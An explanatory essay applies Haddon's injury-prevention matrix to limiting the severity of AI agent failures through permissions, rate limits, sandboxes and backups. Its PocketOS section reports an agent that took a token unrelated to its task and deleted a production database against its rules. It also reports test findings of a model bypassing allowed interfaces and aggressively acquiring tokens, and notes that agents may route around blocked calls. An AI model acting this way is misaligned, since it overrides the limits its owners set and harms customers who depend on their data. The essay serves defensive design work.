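# Limiting the Severity of AI Agent Failures Through the Design of Their Environment

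## What the Haddon matrix is and how it applies to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, often over many steps, rather than only answering in text. It may edit files, send email, pay out money or change a database, and each such action is called a tool call. Agents make mistakes, and the total harm depends on how often failures happen (frequency) and how much harm each one causes (severity).

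Suppose one agent makes a hundred mistakes a year that cost $20 each, and another makes one mistake every ten years that costs $2 million. Average yearly loss is frequency times average severity, so the first agent costs its owner $2,000 a year and the second $200,000. The second agent costs nothing in most years, and anyone who compared the two by counting errors would choose it, even though its average yearly loss is a hundred times larger.

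Severity depends largely on the agent's environment, meaning everything around the model that determines what its actions can do, including permissions, limits, storage, networks and recovery arrangements. For example, a shop might let an agent answer complaints and issue refunds. If the agent misreads one complaint and pays the wrong customer, the shop loses one refund, but if it repeats the same error all night with no cap on payments, the loss grows until somebody notices. An agent's blast radius is the most damage that one failing agent could do with the access it actually has. If the password for the agent's customer database also opens the payroll system, payroll is inside the blast radius even if the owner never intended the agent to have access to it.

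Injury researchers developed the Haddon matrix decades ago to separate how often harmful events happen from how severe they are. It is a grid that sorts safety measures by phase (before, during and after the event) and by what they act on. Its inventor, William Haddon Jr., was an American physician who became the first head of the federal highway safety agency in 1966.

### From blaming drivers to managing energy

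Before the 1940s, most people who studied accidents looked for faults in the people who had them. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a serious air crash as an Allied pilot in the First World War, wanted to know why he had lived when others had died in milder crashes. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written around 1967, Haddon drew on this work for the idea that good design may prevent deaths and injuries even when nobody can prevent the crash. He accepted the value of preventing crashes but thought safety work should also reduce the harm from those that happen.

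Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) recounts how researchers came to identify energy as the cause of injury. In 1949 John Gordon proposed that injuries behave like infectious diseases, with outbreaks, seasons and long-term trends, but he treated objects such as a glass door or a loose board as the counterpart of the germ. Haddon objected that people get hurt without either, and that the true counterpart had to be something without which the injury could not occur. (Epidemiologists call this the "agent", a sense unrelated to AI agents.) In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson identified the agent of injury as energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical, and Haddon reached much the same view independently three months later. The door and the board only carry the energy, as a mosquito carries malaria. Drowning and some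 poisonings had to be covered separately, because in those cases the water or the chemical interferes with the body's own energy exchange. Haddon's *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968) argued for sorting injuries by cause in this way instead of by description.

This gave designers something to work on other than the driver. A body can absorb a great deal of energy if the energy arrives slowly enough or over a wide enough area. Astronauts absorb enormous amounts during launch without harm. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that the researcher John Stapp, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. An engineer can therefore reduce the number of crushed chests by changing the steering column, even if drivers make just as many errors.

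Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would injure an occupant before it was scrapped, in reply to some critics who said crashes were too rare to design for. The risk on each trip was tiny, but it accumulated over the car's life. Risk accumulates in the same way for agents. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, an agent that does 10,000 tasks has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. An owner who runs an agent on many tasks should expect a failure and plan for how severe it could be.

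### The matrix in its road form

Haddon divided the problem of road safety into three phases. Pre-crash factors, such as drunken driving or a blown tyre, make a crash more likely. Crash factors determine whether anyone is hurt in the crash, and how badly. Post-crash factors determine whether people who survive the crash itself stay alive afterwards. Teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh present the phases as three questions: will an event that could injure someone occur, will an injury occur, and how severe will the outcome be?

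The rows of the matrix are the phases, and the columns are the things a safety measure can act on. The entries below come from two published versions, one in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* (Yan and Yu, 2019) and the other in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2011).

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
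|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash | Alcohol, fatigue, experience | Brakes, lighting | Road layout, signs | Speed limits |
| Crash | Seat belt use | Vehicle size, protective design | Guard rails, median barriers | (no entry) |
| Post-crash | Age, frailty | Fuel tank integrity | Congestion, rescue equipment | Insurance, help from family and society |

Haddon listed measures for each phase of a crash. Brake standards belong to the pre-crash phase. Steering assemblies that give way under the driver's chest belong to the crash phase; Haddon compared the older rigid shafts to spears. Proper qualifications for ambulance crews belong to the post-crash phase, which had received the least thought. Haddon quoted a survey of 133 American cities and towns, 38 per cent of which had no agency in control of setting up ambulance services.

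In the 1980 paper, Haddon also filled in the grid for an industrial machine, which is closer to software than road traffic is. Before the event, shields cover the moving parts. During it, an automatic shutoff stops the machine while a worker is caught. Afterward, an emergency release frees a hand that is still trapped.

Haddon attached two principles to the matrix that matter as much as the grid itself. The first is to give priority to proven "passive" measures, which work without people having to do anything, over "active" ones, which require people to do something each time. Purifying a town's water is passive, while boiling one's own water is active. In cars, airbags are passive and seat belts are active. Baker and Haddon noted that when manufacturers fitted buzzers and lights to remind people to wear seat belts, most people found ways around the reminders.

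The other principle is that the best place to intervene is not always the main cause of an accident. A guard rail works whether the driver was drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the road was icy. Pasteurisation makes milk safe even if nobody knows which germ was in it. This is a large advantage with AI agents, because engineers often cannot tell why a model did what it did. A cap on refunds limits the loss whether the model misread a complaint, followed a fraudster's instructions or failed for a reason nobody can explain.

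### Ten strategies, and how many carry over

Alongside the matrix, Haddon drew up a list of ten ways to reduce damage. The list reached its mature form in a short 1970 paper, "On the Escape of Tigers", and was developed further in "Energy Damage and the Ten Countermeasure Strategies" (1973). The 1980 paper widened it from energy to hazards of every kind. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) observed that most of the ten change the surroundings in passive ways. The table follows the 1980 version, and its last column gives the nearest equivalent for a software agent.

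| Strategy | Haddon's example | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | No production of plutonium | Leave the dangerous tool unbuilt |
| 2. Reduce the amount of hazard | Lower vehicle speeds | Narrower permissions, smaller account balances |
| 3. Prevent the release of an existing hazard | Bolts in mine roofs | A person's approval before a risky tool call runs |
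| 4. Modify the rate or spread of release | Brakes, shutoff valves | A rate limit: a cap on how many actions, or how much value, may pass in a given time |
| 5. Separate hazard and target in time or space | Evacuation | Work on a copy of the data; a delay before payments leave |
| 6. Put a barrier between them | Surgeon's gloves | A sandbox: a closed-off computing space with a boundary enforced from outside the agent |
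| 7. Change the hazard's basic qualities | Breakaway roadside poles | Soft delete, which hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period |
| 8. Make the target more resistant | Immunisation | Little |
| 9. Begin to counter damage already done | Rescue of the shipwrecked | Alarms, a stop switch, withdrawal of the agent's passwords and keys |
| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Rebuilding after fires | Backups for data; nothing for a disclosed secret |

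Eight of Haddon's ten strategies have clear counterparts for AI agents, but increasing resistance to damage does not. A body can take a blow below a certain threshold without lasting harm, and vaccination or training can raise such thresholds. A customer's account balance has no such threshold, because a single wrong entry takes full effect. Engineers can have the database reject malformed entries or encrypt the files, but these measures are barriers that don't make the data itself any more resistant.

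Repair can work better in software than in medicine. If data has a good backup, a restored file is identical to the lost one, while a reattached limb is not as good as new. But a leak of someone's private address cannot be repaired once strangers have read it.

The shop could prevent the hazard's creation by giving the agent no refund tool. This would remove all risk of wrong refunds, but the shop set up the agent to pay refunds. Car makers face the same conflict with speed. Haddon expected such conflicts and offered the list as an aid to thinking about options, but gave no formula for choosing among them.

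### The grid for agents

In the matrix for AI agents, the event is the damaging action. It begins when a harmful tool call takes effect and lasts until the harm stops growing. A night of wrong refunds is therefore one event, and a cap that stops the payments partway through is an event-phase measure. In the columns, the model replaces the driver, the tools replace the vehicle, and a single column for surrounding systems replaces both the physical and social environments. Surrounding systems include databases and networks, as well as the staff and rules around them. The agent's environment, as defined above, includes both the tools and the surrounding systems.

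| Phase | Model | Tools | Surrounding systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Training and testing that make damaging actions less likely | No tool for the worst actions; approval before risky calls | Narrow permissions; live data kept apart from test data |
| Event | The model halts on noticing its own error | Rate limits; automatic shutoff | Sandbox boundary; staff with authority to stop the agent |
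| Post-event | The model reports accurately what it did | Logs of tool calls; undo functions | Backups; compensation for the people harmed |

Most alignment work, the research that tries to make AI models behave as people intend, falls in the pre-event cell of the model column. It usually aims to produce a model that does not take the damaging action, which makes it the counterpart of producing better drivers. Some alignment work, such as training a model to admit its mistakes, belongs in a later row of the same column.

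The nine cells need not be equally valuable, and this one arguably deserves more effort than driver education ever did. Safety campaigns have to persuade millions of drivers separately, and they often fail. Baker and Haddon described a case in which viewers on one cable saw a professionally made series of television messages about seat belts many times, while viewers on a second cable did not. Belt use did not rise. By contrast, a developer who retrains a model changes every copy at once. But if all copies share a flaw, one unusual input can set off the same failure in thousands of places on the same day, and the independence assumed in the calculation above no longer holds.

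The distinction between active and passive measures also applies to AI agents, with the model in place of the person who may or may not cooperate. A written instruction never to delete customer records is an active measure, because it protects the records only if the model complies every time. Removing the permission to delete is a passive measure, since the protection no longer depends on the model's compliance.

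### Where the analogy strains

Software harm has no common unit like energy. An engineer can calculate how much energy a steering column must absorb, but cannot calculate the damage from tool calls in a similar way, because it bears no fixed relation to their number or size. For example, deleting a million temporary files may do no harm, while deleting one encryption key may make a company's archive permanently unreadable. The closest equivalent to energy is access, although it cannot be added up. An agent cannot damage what its actions cannot affect, directly or through other people and programs, so access is necessary for harm much as energy is necessary for injury. Haddon himself extended the ten strategies to oil spills, weapons and micro-organisms, among other things, which suggests that they can apply without energy as their basis.

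Haddon counted harmful absences, such as the lack of heat that causes frostbite, as "negative agents." An AI agent can likewise do harm by omission, for instance by failing to pass on an urgent complaint. Haddon also proposed defining injuries as damage that shows within 48 hours, which separates them from slow conditions such as lead poisoning. Damage from software failures can also show quickly or slowly. People notice a deleted website within minutes, but a wrongly altered record may go unnoticed for months, which delays the post-event phase.

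A more serious difficulty is that an agent, unlike a skidding car, can react to its safeguards. If a tool call is blocked, the agent may try another tool that reaches the same result, with no ill intent, because it is still working on its task. The drivers who defeated their seat-belt buzzers are a mild precedent. A stronger one comes from Yan and Yu, who applied the matrix to terrorist bombings of subways and listed the attackers' determination and abilities among the pre-event factors. Their work shows that people can fill in the matrix for a hazard that can reason. It is weak evidence that the resulting measures would hold, because a panel of nine experts produced the entries by discussion, the subject was medical response, and nobody tested the measures against an adversary. A safeguard that has worked against an agent's random errors may still fail if the agent keeps searching for a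 way round it.

Finally, a single action can do all the damage. Haddon noted that a car crash typically does its damage in well under a tenth of a second. Crash-phase measures still work because designers built them in beforehand and because the energy takes some time to arrive. A tool call that e-mails a customer list to a stranger has no such interval. A rate limit can't slow a single message, a shutoff comes too late, and a backup can't undo the disclosure. This leaves the event row empty and little in the post-event row, so the owner can limit the severity of such a failure only in advance, by deciding what the agent can reach.

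## Evidence that surroundings decide how bad an error becomes

Haddon's case for working on severity rests on the factual claim that similar failures do very different amounts of harm in different surroundings. The ideal test would repeat one failure and change only the surroundings, but with disasters, engineers can do that only in simulation. Otherwise they have to compare machines or roads that also differ in other ways, or measure one road before and after it is rebuilt.

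### A simulated landing at Muan

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan International Airport in South Korea. Birds had struck both engines, and the pilots had shut down the less damaged one. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway, hit a concrete mound supporting the localiser, a set of antennas that guides landing aircraft, and burst into flames. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

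The transport ministry commissioned a simulation from a structural engineering institute in Seoul, and an opposition lawmaker, Kim Eun-hye, disclosed its main findings in January 2026. The New York Times obtained the report, and the Oman Observer reprinted its article as *Runway wall caused the South Korean plane crash* (2026). According to the article, the simulated aircraft touched down at 373 km/h, slid about 1,160 metres and hit the mound at 259 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the aircraft still had nearly half of its touchdown kinetic energy at impact.

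The engineers then ran the same landing with the antennas on breakable supports. The aircraft went through the antennas and the perimeter wall, slid a further 630 metres and stopped largely intact, with no severe injuries on board. Stopping from 259 km/h over 630 metres takes an average deceleration of about 0.4 g, which is gentler than an emergency stop in a car, although any jolt at the wall could have been stronger than this average.

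Press accounts differ on the stopping distance. Reuters' *Jeju Air crash victims could have all survived without concrete barrier* (2026) and AFP's *S. Korea plane crash victims would have lived but for runway barrier* give 770 metres for ground with no obstacle, while Nelson's *South Korea admits concrete mound in Jeju Air crash was unsafe* (2026) gives 630 metres for the same case. The 770-metre figure probably applies to open ground and the 630-metre figure to the breakable supports, because breaking through antennas and a wall uses up energy.

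The ministry at first defended the mound as legal. Nelson reports that the ministry has since admitted that the mound stood 199 metres from the end of the runway and that anything within 240 metres had to be breakable. According to AVweb's *Audit Ties Noncompliant Airport Structures To Jeju Air Crash*, state auditors found the same defect in 14 localiser installations at eight airports, and officials had wrongly certified such structures for up to 22 years.

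Complying with the distance rule alone might not have saved anyone. A solid mound 241 metres out would have satisfied the rule as Nelson describes it, and the aircraft would still have hit it at high speed. *Muan Airport fails to meet safety regulations on localizer setup* raises a similar doubt, since the aircraft also struck an outer wall 323 metres from the runway. In the simulation, changing the material was what saved lives.

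Of the evidence in this section, only the simulation holds the failure constant, with the same bird strikes, pilots' decisions and touchdown speed in both runs. But its assumptions are hard to check. Kim's office declined to share the full report with Reuters, and the press accounts, including the one from The New York Times, which obtained a copy, omit the engineers' assumptions about the ground, the wall and the risk of fire. WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports that investigators had still announced no formal cause when police sought the indictments in August 2026, accusing the officials of falsely stating that the localisers met the regulations. However, the main finding embarrassed the ministry that paid for the work, which makes a slant in the ministry's favour less likely. Some of the victims' relatives do suspect such a slant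 in a smaller finding, that a concrete slab added in 2024 made no significant difference to the deaths.

Muan also says little about how often surroundings matter this much. People studied the mound because 179 people had died at it.

### One software fault in two radiation machines

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the software fault behind two of them, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but the fault injured no one.

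The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbs most of the energy. The operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. The routine that set the beam missed any later correction, while a separate routine read the new entry and moved the equipment to its electron position. The patient then received a beam set for X-rays with no filter in its path.

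The first patient overdosed by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, should have received 180 rads. Simulations later put his dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. He died of complications five months after the overdose. The second Tyler patient died within three weeks. The machine had an automatic shutoff, but it took about 0.3 seconds to cut the beam, which was too slow to prevent the harm.

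After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the fault in the centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then not at all for months. Borger found that certain odd sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same bug as in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, independent electrical circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in the wrong state. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these circuits in the newer Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

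This comparison is not an experiment, and the two machines differed in more than their circuits. It also covers only one fault, not all six accidents. But Borger could trigger the fault and see the circuits stop it, so the circuits clearly explain the different outcomes. A difference in accident counts would be weaker evidence because it could have many causes.

The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid a bug in its software. Because nobody got hurt, nobody recognised the bug until it had killed people in the Therac-25, for which AECL's engineers had reused some of the older machine's routines. The Therac-20's good record had depended on both its software and its circuits. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors and gave no justification for putting the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

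The owner of an AI agent can wrongly credit the agent for safety that its permissions provide. If an agent has never deleted a customer record, it may never have tried, or the database may have refused each attempt. The owner needs to know which before loosening the permissions, and only a log of refused tool calls can distinguish the two.

The circuits worked because they did not depend on the program they guarded against. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An agent's spending limit has the equivalent weakness if the agent's own code enforces it.

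### What explains a death on the road

Sweden's Vision Zero policy holds that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Data Collection* explains that investigators working under this policy look into why a crash was serious enough to kill someone. The Safe System approach, the wider international version of the policy, makes designers ultimately responsible for the safety of the whole road system.

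Planners who follow the Safe System approach begin with what a human body can survive. *Rural Road Design According to the Safe System Approach* (Stigson, Kullgren and Andersson, 2022) gives the resulting speed limits as 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians or cyclists, 50 km/h where they may hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they may meet head-on. Higher speeds are acceptable only where the layout rules out both side and head-on collisions. The permitted speed therefore depends on the protection around the driver, regardless of the driver's skill.

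Some studies have blamed human error for a part in over 90 per cent of road crashes. *General Principles of Infrastructure Safety Management*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), accepts that error is common but says the road has the greatest influence on how severe a crash is. It cites a 2008 study by Helena Stigson and colleagues, which examined whether the road, the car or the road user had fallen short of Vision Zero's criteria in Sweden's fatal car crashes of 2004. Of the 230 deaths that could be classified this way, only the road fell short in 75, only the road user in 43 and only the car in 27. Two or all three fell short in the other 85.

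That result depends on how strict the study's criteria are. A fast road without a central barrier automatically fails them, and most country roads have no such barrier, so the study was bound to count the road as a factor in many deaths. It also counted shortcomings only in fatal crashes, without comparing them with traffic that arrived safely.

*A safe road transport system* (Stigson, 2009) and related slides compare shares of rural traffic with shares of deaths. According to Stigson, sober, belted drivers who were not speeding excessively accounted for 94.8 per cent of all rural traffic and 100 of 217 deaths. Those on divided roads, which keep opposing traffic apart, accounted for 33.2 per cent of all rural traffic and 11 deaths, while those on undivided roads accounted for 61.6 per cent and 89 deaths. Per unit of traffic, these careful drivers died about 4.4 times as often on undivided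 roads as on divided ones.

The same Swedish figures also show how much drivers' behaviour matters. The 5.2 per cent of traffic that broke at least one of the three rules accounted for 117 deaths, a rate about 21 times that of everyone else. Part of the difference is frequency, since drunk drivers crash more, and part is severity, since unbelted people die in crashes that others survive. An agent's owner would likewise be wrong to neglect the model because the permissions were good.

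Crash recorders come closer to isolating severity, because they measure the forces in crashes that have already happened. Using data from cars fitted with recorders, Stigson found that head-on collisions and single-car crashes into rigid roadside objects were the most severe, and single-car crashes into objects that deform were the least severe. No recorded crash on a divided road was severe enough to give an occupant more than a 10 per cent risk of serious or fatal injury. The results for rigid objects are consistent with the danger found in the Muan simulation.

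### Roads before and after rebuilding

Divided roads may differ from undivided ones in traffic, junctions and surroundings. Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing crashes on the same road before and after a rebuild. However, authorities tend to rebuild roads after bad years, and crashes usually fall back toward the average after a bad year even without a rebuild, an effect called regression to the mean. Researchers correct for this with the Empirical Bayes method, which combines a road's own crash record with the number of crashes expected on similar roads.

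Elvik, Ulstein and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects*, studied the conversion of a Norwegian two-lane road into a divided four-lane motorway. Seventy-one people died or were seriously injured in the seven years before the work, and 11 in the seven years after it. Recorded injury accidents also fell, from 185 to 123, but the researchers attributed nearly all of that drop to long-term trends and regression to the mean.

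Sweden has a cheaper design, the 2+1 road, which has three lanes and a wire-rope barrier between opposing traffic. The middle lane alternates between the two directions. *Säker framkomlighet* (Vadeby and Björketun, 2016) compared narrow roads before and after conversion, with other rural roads as a control group. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (Elvik, 2017) pooled 154 estimates from 44 studies. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

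| Change | Deaths and serious injuries | Injury crashes | Severe harm per injury crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road to divided motorway (Elvik and colleagues) | −75% | −3% | −74% |
| Narrow road to 2+1 with barrier (Vadeby and Björketun) | −62% | −29% (not significant) | −46% |
| Junction to roundabout (Elvik) | −65% (fatal crashes only) | −40% | −42% |

In every row, severe harm fell by much more than the number of injury crashes. The Norwegian motorway shows this most clearly, because injury crashes were about as frequent as before but far fewer people died or were seriously injured. Roundabouts reduce both the number of injury crashes and their severity, but their effect on crashes that only damage vehicles is unclear.

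The motorway involved more than a barrier, and 11 casualties is a small number. The Swedish follow-up was short, and Swedish police recorded injuries poorly in 2014, although the poor recording should have affected the control roads too. An earlier Swedish evaluation helps separate the effect of the barrier from that of the new lanes. iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* reproduces its results, in which 2+1 roads with a 90 km/h limit and a barrier had 63 per cent fewer deaths and serious injuries than normal for such roads. Those with the same limit and only a painted divide had 31 per cent fewer. A painted divide relies on drivers to stay on their side, so the difference is also some evidence for Haddon's preference for passive measures.

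Changes meant to make surroundings safer can also cause harm. A barrier beside a flat verge, where a car could have rolled to a stop, gives drivers something to hit, and PIARC warns that such barriers may increase crashes. Roundabouts reduce injuries to pedestrians, but Stigson and colleagues cite studies in which more cyclists were hurt after roundabouts were built.

### Do protected people take more risks?

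The best-known objection to all this is risk compensation, which the economist Sam Peltzman raised in 1975. People who feel protected have less reason to be careful, so a driver with a seat belt may drive faster or pay less attention. Peltzman concluded from American data that risk compensation had cancelled almost all the benefit of car safety regulation. Some of the data suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did, and that non-fatal accidents rose.

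Later work has given less support to the strong version of this claim. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws and use across the American states, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the federal government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more careless.

If a safeguard cuts the average severity of failures by a share *s*, total harm falls as long as failures become less than 1/(1 − *s*) times as frequent. On the Norwegian motorway *s* was about 0.74, so injury accidents would have had to nearly quadruple to cancel the benefit. Drivers may well have taken less care on the new road, but injury accidents still fell by 3 per cent.

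The people in charge can also compensate for added safety by allowing more risk. When Sweden put barriers on its narrow roads, it raised the speed limit on almost all of them from 90 to 100 km/h, and deaths and serious injuries still fell by 62 per cent. In the older results that iRAP reproduces, barrier roads of the same general type had 63 per cent fewer deaths and serious injuries than normal with a 90 km/h limit, but only 39 per cent fewer with a 110 km/h limit. The roads may have differed in other ways, but the authorities seem to have given up some of the added safety for higher speeds. Owners of agents face a similar temptation to give an agent more tools once its sandbox has worked for a few months, and each new tool reduces the safety margin.

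Staff at the Therac-25 clinics are a closer parallel to people who supervise agents. One operator testified that instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. She had also become insensitive to the machine's constant error messages, an early case of what is now called approval fatigue. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, staff saw a strange burn on a patient and ruled out an overdose, partly because the manufacturer, AECL, had told users that recent changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. These recollections come from only a few clinics, so they can't show how common such reactions are.

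The trust did so much harm because the protection did not exist. An equally relaxed operator on a Therac-20 would only have blown a fuse. This makes it risky for an agent's owner to count a watchful employee and an automatic limit as two independent safeguards. The employee will probably watch less once the limit is there, so the limit has to be strong enough to hold with nobody watching.

Even an effective limit covers only one kind of harm. If a shop caps its agent's refunds, the staff may decide the money is safe and stop reading the agent's messages to customers. They would then miss the false promises and disclosed addresses they used to catch while checking payments, which the cap does nothing to prevent.

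## Listing what an agent can reach and the worst it could do

A refund cap protects the shop only against the loss its owner had in mind when setting it. Before choosing any limits, the owner needs to list the credentials the agent could find, the tools it could use, the worst single action each tool allows, and the people outside the business whom that action would hurt.

A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder use a system. Owners tend to forget the credentials that they didn't give the agent but that it could find. A coding agent can usually read many of the files on the machine where it runs, and developers leave keys in settings files, old scripts and other programs' saved logins. The simplest check is to log in with the agent's user account and search for credentials.

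Each entry should record what the credential permits, which may be far more than its creator needed. For example, a team might create a "workspace token" with the hosting company Railway to automate a single project. Railway warns in its documentation that the token gives access to every project in the workspace and that customers should treat it as administrator access.

Some tools, such as one that refunds an order, are easy to describe. A command line is harder because it can do whatever the user account and any credentials it can reach allow. Its worst action often has to be listed as "anything", which is a reason for the owner to remove credentials from the machine before working on the agent's instructions.

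To identify the worst single action an agent could take, the owner should assume the most damaging call the system would accept, aimed at the worst possible target. The target can change by accident. Fortune (2026) reported that one engineer lost a live website because a setup mistake on a new laptop made the site look safe to delete. If an action can be taken through two routes, such as a website and a programming interface, the list needs a separate line for each, because their protections may differ.

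### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the database's host, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

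According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit where Railway keeps a database. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production data.

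Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could be used to delete anything else. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was account-wide, the broadest kind Railway offers, and concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token made this kind the easiest to end up with. According to Railway's *Public API*, such a token allows any action its owner may take, in every workspace the owner belongs to.

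A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command through an older part of the API, the interface that programs use, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway had already built the safeguard that would have saved the database, but had not added it to that part of the API. An owner who tested a deletion on the dashboard would have seen the delay and could easily have concluded that all deletions were reversible.

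Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single workspace and some to a single project. They seem to mean different kinds of limits. Railway's documentation describes the tokens that customers create on the dashboard by the part of the account they cover, while Crane also wanted to limit the type of action, so that a token for domains could change only domains. A token limited to the project's staging area should have failed against a production volume. But if Crane needed to change domains in production, a token for the production area might still have allowed the deletion.

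### The dispute over the backups

Crane at first reported that the backups were gone too. He said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Railway had warned, in documentation published before the incident, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups, and that the old deletion route had only made the customer's backups "look unavailable".

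The recovery supports Railway's claim that a usable copy existed. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, by the Sunday, two days after the deletion, and that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Cooper's statement makes clear which copy the engineers used.

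Crane's argument is stronger about what a customer could count on. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether recovery was possible. A later Railway guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still says that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies exported and stored elsewhere survive the loss of a volume or project. In an inventory, the owner should count a copy as a backup only if the business can restore it without the supplier's help. A supplier may be able to restore the data from a private copy, as happened here, but the owner cannot test that copy beforehand or know how long it will take to arrive.

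The copy arrived too late for the rental firms. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars and staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. An inventory that covered only PocketOS's own losses would have left out these firms, which had not chosen the agent or the token.

Railway then applied the 48-hour wait to deletions through the API too, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab says it also delayed the deletion of backups and planned to make the reach of each token clearer. These changes address the route the agent took, but a similar one may have stayed open. On Railway's support forum, the customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume on 7 May. Support replied that there was a 48-hour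 grace period if the customer had deleted the old volume, but gave a worse outlook if they had wiped it. Because "delete" and "wipe" sound like the same action, someone drawing up an inventory could easily list them as one.

### Why the list should ignore how the model usually behaves

Leaving an action off the list because the model seems unlikely to take it is unsafe, as the published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show. Anthropic's system card for the model, its report on how it tested the model, describes more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which invited the agent to do something destructive. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, and one of the risky actions Anthropic names is "nuking data volumes". A PocketOS engineer who read this might have left volume deletion off the list.

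Other results in the same system card point the other way. When Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks on a simulated computer, it frequently found workarounds without asking for approval. Some used exposed APIs, although the instructions allowed only the graphical interface. Telling the model not to be over-eager did not stop this. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a further finding that the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use.

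These findings are compatible, because a model can be more careful on average and still take a destructive step in an unusual situation. Its caution also does not change what a token permits. PocketOS had written rules for the agent, which Crane says the agent broke. When asked to explain itself afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of why it acted, but the token was not limited to staging, and anyone could have checked that beforehand.

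The list should also include credentials stored with suppliers. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted stored customer variables, the settings in which programs commonly keep their keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85 per cent of the total. A customer who had listed those keys and what each one opened would have known which to replace first. The list is also useful when an agent can read the variables, because the agent then has every key in them.

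### The shop's refund agent

The shop's inventory might look like this, with the unintended payroll access on the last line.

| Credential | Tool | Worst single action | Who outside the shop is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Refunds | Refund €40 to the wrong person | The customer who was owed the money |
| Customer database password | Database commands | Delete all 200,000 customer records | Customers with open orders or complaints |
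| E-mail login | Sending messages | Send the customer list to a stranger | Everyone on the list |
| Customer database password, which also opens payroll | Database commands | Delete the payroll records | Employees' families, if wages arrive late |

The refund line looks the least alarming, because one wrong refund costs so little. The danger is repetition. DigitalToday, summarising a CNBC report, relates a real case from Suja Viswesan, an executive at IBM, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The account gives no figure for the loss, but a shop can estimate its own with a simple formula:

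Loss = actions per hour × hours until stopped × cost per action × share not undone

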